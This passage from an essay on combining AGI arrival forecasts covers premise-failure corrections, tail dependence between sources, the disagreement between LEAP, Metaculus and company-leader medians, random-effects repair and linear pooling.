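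Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for this situation. They were writing about catastrophes such as an accident at a particle accelerator. When an expert's calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. The overall chance is the probability if the argument holds, times the chance that it holds, plus the probability if it fails, times the chance that it fails. Applied to a late arrival of AGI in the central case, this gives

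0.9 × 6.05% + 0.1 × 61.0% ≈ 11.5%.

The 61% is the chance of waiting more than 40 years when the median is 50. A premise with a 10% chance of failing nearly doubles the late tail and lifts it above the 11.0% that each source published. Changing ρ could not do this, because even a correlation of 1 only returns the pool to a single source's 11.0%. Correcting a single source for the same premise would raise its figure to 16%. The pooled median moves by little more than a year, to 16.2 years, so someone who checked only the central date would hardly notice.

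If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2066, the premise is slightly more likely than not to have failed. Allowing a 10% chance that the premise is wrong raises the chance of waiting more than 80 years from 0.4% to 3.2%, and almost nine tenths of that 3.2% comes from the cases where it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues stress that their correction matters most when the original probability is very low. Suppose an argument puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The corrected probability is about one in a million. A probability of 10% would barely change. The AGI example shows the same effect in the independent pool's late tail, which rises almost tenfold, from 0.7% to 6.7%.

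Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty could make a late arrival less likely as easily as more likely, but they argue that when a probability is already close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. For AGI, the direction of the change depends on the premise. The premise above delays AGI, so it slightly lowers the chance of arrival within 4 years, from 1.8% to 1.7%. If the 10% risk were instead that AI can speed up its own development far more than the sources assumed, with a median of 5 years, that chance would rise to 5.5%, which is also higher than any of the sources published.

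The 10% chance that the premises fail is a guess. For comparison, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and they treat retractions as a lower limit on serious flaws. Premises about a technology that doesn't exist yet are surely less reliable than biomedical papers. A 9% chance of failure would be enough to raise the probability of very late dates in the central case to the level a single source gives.

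Double counting is a more serious difficulty. If the forecasters already gave the premise a 10% chance of failing when they chose a log spread of 0.8, adding the failure again makes the tail too fat. Forecasters rarely state which possibilities their published forecasts include, so I would apply the correction only to premises they seem to take for granted. Ord and colleagues add that a second argument reduces the risk of a hidden flaw if the two arguments are independent.

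### When extreme errors come together

A failed premise can make sources share larger errors at the extremes than their usual correlation implies. In the bell-curve model behind the tables, however, the larger one source's miss, the less likely another source is to share it. Suppose two sources have an error correlation of 0.5, and one expected AGI much too soon. If a miss of that size should happen one time in ten, the other source has a 32% chance of missing at least as badly in the same direction. For a one-in-a-thousand miss, that chance falls to 5%.

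Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, compare this model with one in which extremes do come together. Both are copulas, which are rules for how quantities move together that leave each quantity's own distribution unchanged. The bell-curve version is the Gaussian copula and the alternative is the Gumbel copula. With the Gumbel copula set to the same rank correlation (a measure of how consistently two quantities rise and fall together), the two models give these figures:

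| First source's miss | Chance the second misses as badly, Gaussian | Chance the second misses as badly, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 41% |

The chance keeps falling towards zero in the Gaussian column, for any correlation below 1, but never drops below 41% in the Gumbel column. Yet a correlation calculated from ordinary errors would look much the same in both. Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 simulated pairs from each model, with a correlation of about 0.7. Both quantities exceeded two standard deviations in 43 Gaussian pairs and 70 Gumbel pairs, and three standard deviations in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

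Banks relied on the Gaussian version before the financial crisis of 2007–08. They bundled loans and sold claims on the bundle, and the safest claims typically lost money only if about 20% of the bundle defaulted. In the standard model, each borrowing company depended on a market factor common to all and a factor of its own, the same structure as shared and private error. In a crisis, defaults cluster far more than this model allows. The prices of different claims on one bundle also implied different correlations, so no single correlation fitted the whole range of losses.

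Donnelly and Embrechts blame the misuse of the mathematics, not the mathematics itself, and note that many specialists had pointed out the flaw. They also describe a premise that many people shared, that house prices could only go up.

If the AGI sources depend on each other more at the extremes than the central case assumes, its tails are too thin. If the sources nearly always had their largest errors together, pooling would remove almost no probability from the far tails, and the chance of arrival within 4 years would be closer to a single source's 4.9% than to 1.8%. Checking pairs of sources may not be enough to determine how dependent they are at the extremes. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) defines separate kinds of tail independence for pairs, for larger groups and for the whole set.

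Giving each source fatter tails is not enough to fix this. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examines 40,000 simulations from the site's 2020 forecast. Trump had about a 1% chance of winning New Jersey, which one would expect only in a national landslide. But in the simulations where he won it, he won neighbouring Pennsylvania, a swing state, just 39% of the time. The two states' results had an overall correlation of 0.43, but it faded away in the tails. One suspected cause was that FiveThirtyEight had given each state its own wide-tailed error, but this explained only part of the problem, because many of the correlations were also implausibly low.

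Someone who corrects AGI forecasts for overconfidence could make a similar mistake. Suppose the real variance of each source's errors is twice the published one, and the published part has a correlation of 0.5. The chance of arrival within 4 years then depends on who has the extra error:

- 3.9% if the extra error is private to each source
- 7.0% if it has the same correlation as the rest
- 9.7% if all four sources share it completely

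Extreme misses may be less alike than this suggests, because Cooke found weaker dependence in experts' 90% ranges. Cooke could still reject independence for most experts, including nine out of ten on a panel about carbon dioxide emissions. A 90% range also tests only one-in-ten misses, where the Gaussian and Gumbel models are still fairly close. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts to test one-in-a-thousand misses about AI, so I trust the central case's 6.0% for a late arrival more than its 1.8% for an early one, and I put very little trust in its 2-year figure.

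### Which decisions depend on which tail

The early tail matters for anything that has to be ready before AGI arrives, such as emergency plans, security at AI laboratories and methods for controlling the systems. If a plan costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth having when the chance of needing it exceeds 1%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is above that threshold in the central case but only about 0.05% in the independent pool. The late tail matters for commitments whose benefits take decades to arrive, including pensions, long careers and new fields of research. Someone who gives up a pension because they are certain AGI will come by 2066 is assuming that the chance of a later arrival is close to zero.

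## When the sources disagree more than their intervals allow

The four invented sources all had the same median, but the medians of real sources are decades apart. This is the strongest objection to assuming a correlation as high as 0.5, because if researchers, platforms, superforecasters and company leaders were nearly copies of one another, their dates should cluster.

Near-copies give similar forecasts. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes a language model that forecast growth, inflation and unemployment while playing many different personas. The middle half of its forecasts mostly spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the span among human forecasters. Yet the humans were not consistently more accurate. The model's errors were often about as large as theirs, and identical in seven of 16 comparisons.

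### Observed and expected disagreement

Only private error can make the medians differ, so their variance on the log scale should be about (1−ρ)σ². With a log spread (σ) of 0.8, the expected variance is 0.64 if the sources are independent and 0.32 if ρ is 0.5.

The newest medians, counted from the start of 2027, are these:

| Source | Median | Years away | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2050 | 23 | 3.14 |
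| LEAP superforecasters | 2047 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Metaculus | November 2030 | 3.9 | 1.36 |
| Company leaders | About the start of 2029 | 2 | 0.69 |

The Metaculus figure comes from the site's listing at some point after mid-May 2026 and is nearly two years earlier than the March median. Its quartiles are March 2028 and October 2036. The company leaders publish no median, so their figure is the midpoint of the 2027–2030 range in Sarma and colleagues.

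The logarithms average 2.05, or 7.7 years. Their squared distances from that average add up to 4.39, and dividing by three (one less than the number of sources) gives a variance of 1.46. That is 2.3 times the variance expected from independent sources and 4.6 times the variance expected from sources with a correlation of 0.5. If errors follow a bell curve, independent sources would disagree this much by chance about once in 13 tries, and sources with a correlation of 0.5 would do so about once in 300.

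The objection is right that a correlation of 0.5 does not fit, but lowering the correlation doesn't solve the problem. Independence raises the expected variance only to 0.64, and even −1/3, the lowest average correlation that four sources can have, raises it only to 0.85. Something other than ρ must be wrong, and in that case we can't infer ρ from the medians. Their expected variance depends on the product of (1−ρ) and σ², so forecasts can be widely scattered even when ρ is large, if σ is large enough.

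The figure of 1.46 is sensitive to small changes in the dates, because logarithms magnify small differences between short waits. Counting from spring 2026 instead of the start of 2027 lowers it to 1.18. Moving the company leaders' median to four years away lowers it to 0.96, and moving it to one year raises it to 2.2. The LEAP medians also assume the panelists agree that AGI exists before 2100. Removing that condition would lengthen both waits and raise the variance to about 1.8. All these figures are at least three times 0.32.

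Giving Metaculus its own log spread, about 1.5 based on the new quartiles, narrows the gap further. If the shared variance stays at 0.32, the expected variance of the medians rises to about 0.72, half the observed variance.

The disagreement is also uneven, because the medians form two clusters. The two LEAP panels are three years apart, with a typical wait of about 21 years. Metaculus and the company leaders are two years apart, and their typical wait is about 2.8 years, shorter by a factor of nearly eight.

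### Different definitions of AGI

Forecasters who define AGI differently can give different dates even if they expect the same events. Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, with a looser definition. Its median is 3 September 2027, more than three years before the median for the stricter question, although both questions have nearly 2,000 forecasters.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and of its effects on society. LEAP's definition leans towards deployment because it includes conditions on availability, running cost and the panelists' agreement. Metaculus asks only when someone will devise, test and announce a system that meets its conditions. If LEAP switched to the Metaculus definition, losing the deployment conditions would probably make its dates earlier, but the robotics requirement might make them later.

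Suppose switching definitions would halve both LEAP waits, to 11.5 and 10 years. The variance of the four medians would fall from 1.46 to 0.68. That is still about twice the 0.32 expected at a correlation of 0.5, but chance would produce a variance at least that large about once in 11 tries, so it would be very weak evidence that the sources disagree more than their intervals allow. To bring the variance down to 0.32, the switch would have to divide the LEAP waits by 3.3. That would move the experts' median from 2050 to 2034, which seems like a lot for a change of definition.

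The right way to put forecasts on one definition is to find people who have answered both questions and take the ratio of their expected waits for the two milestones. Hadshar made such comparisons with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Their dates implied that the tournament's "advanced AI" was an easier milestone than either AGI as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it or "transformative AI", meaning AI with an enormous effect on the economy. Ratios from 2022 are now too old, but LEAP could obtain a current one by adding the Metaculus question to its next wave.

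Until someone does this, a pool of the four sources has no clear meaning. If it gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, half of the forecasts behind that number are about one event and half are about others.

Different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that it remains substantial even among people who share a definition and have the same information.

### Intervals that are too narrow

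The sources' intervals may also be too narrow. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected variance would be 1.46 if each source's log spread were 1.71 instead of 0.8. The real variance of each source's errors would then be 4.6 times the published variance. For economists' forecasts one to two years ahead, the equivalent factor was between two and four, so overconfidence could plausibly explain most, but perhaps not all, of the disagreement.

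The Metaculus forecast is already close to the required width. If all four sources had its log spread of 1.5, the expected variance of their medians at a correlation of 0.5 would be about 1.1. Using lognormal approximations, the Metaculus forecast gives about a 12% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, the LEAP experts' median, while the experts' forecast gives less than a 2% chance that it arrives before the Metaculus median.

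The LEAP panelists also show signs of overconfidence. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in the experts' forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people, and found that each accounts for about half. If the panelists were well calibrated and their errors had the correlation of 0.39 that Cooke measured within panels, disagreement would account for only 38%. An even split would fit that correlation if the real variance of each person's errors were about 1.6 times what they state. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because panelists who read the questions differently would produce the same pattern.

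A forecaster who learns that others disagree has a reason to widen their own interval. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their estimate was further from the group's. Some did, but others may have been consistently too confident or too cautious. Among the AGI sources, those further from the centre of 7.7 years do not tend to give wider ranges. The company leaders are furthest from it and usually give no range. The LEAP experts are next furthest, and their log spread is little more than half that of Metaculus, which is closer to the centre.

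If the sources disagree because their intervals are too narrow, each source's interval needs widening before pooling. Widening each source to a log spread of 1.71, with a correlation of 0.5, gives a pooled log spread of 1.35 and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 44 years. The pooled interval is so wide because widening the sources increases their shared error as well as their private error.

### Groups that lean in opposite directions

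The gap between the two pairs might instead come from opposite biases. On the questions Todd scored, company leaders slightly overestimated AI progress, while experts and superforecasters underestimated it. Where researchers work also seems to matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading AI companies. The interviews can't show which group is biased, since optimists may choose to work at AI companies and company researchers may also know more.

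A known bias should be corrected before pooling. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months, which multiplies their waits by one to three. The midpoint of that range on the logarithmic scale, about 1.7, would lengthen their two years to 3.5. This would reduce the variance of the medians from 1.46 to 1.04 and move the centre of the pool from 7.7 to 8.9 years.

That correction makes the pool later, even though Todd found that the groups with late dates had made the larger errors. Correcting only the leaders would be a mistake, but nobody knows how much to correct the others. The LEAP experts overestimated the wait for a Millennium Prize solution by a factor of about 12. Dividing their AGI wait by 12 would leave less than two years, putting AGI before the company leaders' date. But on benchmarks related to AI research, Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were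 mostly accurate. The direction of the experts' bias is fairly well supported, but its size varies too much between questions to give a usable factor for AGI.

Biases of unknown size can partly cancel in an average, but how well they cancel depends on which sources are included. Suppose the two LEAP panels are biased late by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, which makes their waits 65% too long, while Metaculus and the company leaders are biased early by the same amount. The average is then unbiased. If Metaculus instead has no bias, the average is about 13% too long, and adding two researcher surveys with the same bias as LEAP would make it 28% too long. Gathering more of the easily available forecasts can therefore make the bias worse.

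### The repair from meta-analysis

When trials of the same drug disagree more than their margins of error allow, medical researchers typically estimate the missing variance and add it to each trial's own variance before averaging. This is usually called a random-effects model, and the added variance is written τ².

With equally precise sources, τ² is the observed variance minus the expected one. For the AGI medians at a correlation of 0.5, that is

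τ² = 1.46 − 0.32 = 1.14.

Each source's private variance rises from 0.32 to 1.46, and averaging four sources divides this by four. The shared variance of 0.32 stays as it was, because gaps between sources contain no information about it. The pooled variance is therefore

0.32 + 1.46/4 ≈ 0.69,

which is slightly more than the 0.64 that a single source claims. The effective number of sources is 0.64/0.69, or about 0.93. Without the repair it was 1.6. Using the other values of ρ changes the repaired figure to 1.3 (at 0.2) or 0.79 (at 0.7).

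The effective number is below one because it compares the pool with the precision implied by a single source's stated interval. Adding the extra variance implies that no source is that precise. Each source then has a total variance of 0.32 + 1.46 = 1.78, and the pool is as precise as 2.6 independent sources with that variance. An effective number below one therefore doesn't mean that a planner would do better to pick one source and ignore the others.

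The repaired pool has a median of 7.7 years and an 80% interval from 2.7 to 22 years, or September 2029 to May 2049. The independent pool's interval, from 4.6 to 12.9 years, contains none of the four medians it was built from. The repaired interval contains two, and the other two lie just outside it.

Four medians are too few to estimate τ² well. A 95% confidence interval for the variance of the medians runs from 0.47 to about 20, so the effective number could be as high as 1.5 or far below one. The pooled median is uncertain too. Treating the two LEAP panels as one source, on the grounds that they hardly differ, would lower it from 7.7 to 5.5 years.

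The repair also treats all the extra error as independent between sources. That is reasonable if the sources have unrelated biases, some toward early dates and some toward late ones. But if overconfidence is the cause, the sources share part of the extra error, and the repaired interval is too narrow.

### A linear pool of the same four

A linear pool, which averages the sources' probabilities, needs no estimate of τ² or ρ. The next table compares it with the other pools, using the four real medians and, for simplicity, a published log spread of 0.8 for every source.

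| Pool | Log spread | Median, years | 80% interval, years | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI after 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 0.40 | 7.7 | 4.6 to 12.9 | 5% | 0.002% |
| ρ = 0.5, no repair | 0.63 | 7.7 | 3.4 to 17 | 15% | 0.5% |
| ρ = 0.5, extra private variance | 0.83 | 7.7 | 2.7 to 22 | 21% | 2.4% |
| ρ = 0.5, every source widened | 1.35 | 7.7 | 1.4 to 44 | 31% | 11% |
| Linear pool | 1.32 | 8.1 | 1.3 to 42 | 34% | 11% |

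The linear pool uses the published intervals unchanged, but it is almost exactly as wide as the pool in which every source is widened. All its extra width comes from the distance between the medians.

The linear pool has a different shape, however. On the logarithmic scale it has two peaks, at about 3.3 and 19 years, with a shallow dip around 7 years, close to where the other pools peak. Plotting the same forecast by calendar year hides the dip because it spreads the later probability over more years, leaving a single peak in 2028 and a long tail.

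The case for the repaired pool is strongest if each source is a noisy estimate of the same quantity. One group may put too much weight on benchmarks and another may be too slow to notice new results, with the truth probably somewhere among them. Averaging the estimates then reduces error, but a linear pool loses that benefit. It also gives a badly mistaken source a quarter of the probability, however implausible its date.

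The linear pool makes more sense if the sources disagree about which of two futures is coming. Field and colleagues found that researchers agreed AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but their predictions diverged over what happens once AI systems can develop AI by themselves. Dates around 2030 are plausible if progress then accelerates sharply, and dates around 2050 are plausible if it meets obstacles that more research effort can't quickly remove. An average of about 2035 could describe both futures poorly. The linear pool gives weight to both, so a planner can prepare for each.

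The evidence slightly favours the linear pool for these four sources, because their medians form two groups and the sources seem to disagree about a specific question. But the linear pool doesn't correct a false premise that all four sources share, and it doesn't give a meaningful result when the forecasts define AGI differently. Two peaks in the pooled distribution could appear simply because half the sources were predicting an easier milestone.

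The linear pool also updates more usefully as time passes. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, each source's weight should change in proportion to the probability it gave that outcome. The company leaders' weight would fall from 25% to about 7%, and the combined weight of the two LEAP panels would rise from 50% to 74%. In the repaired pool, the same news would only cut off the part of the curve before 2031, without changing how much each source counts.
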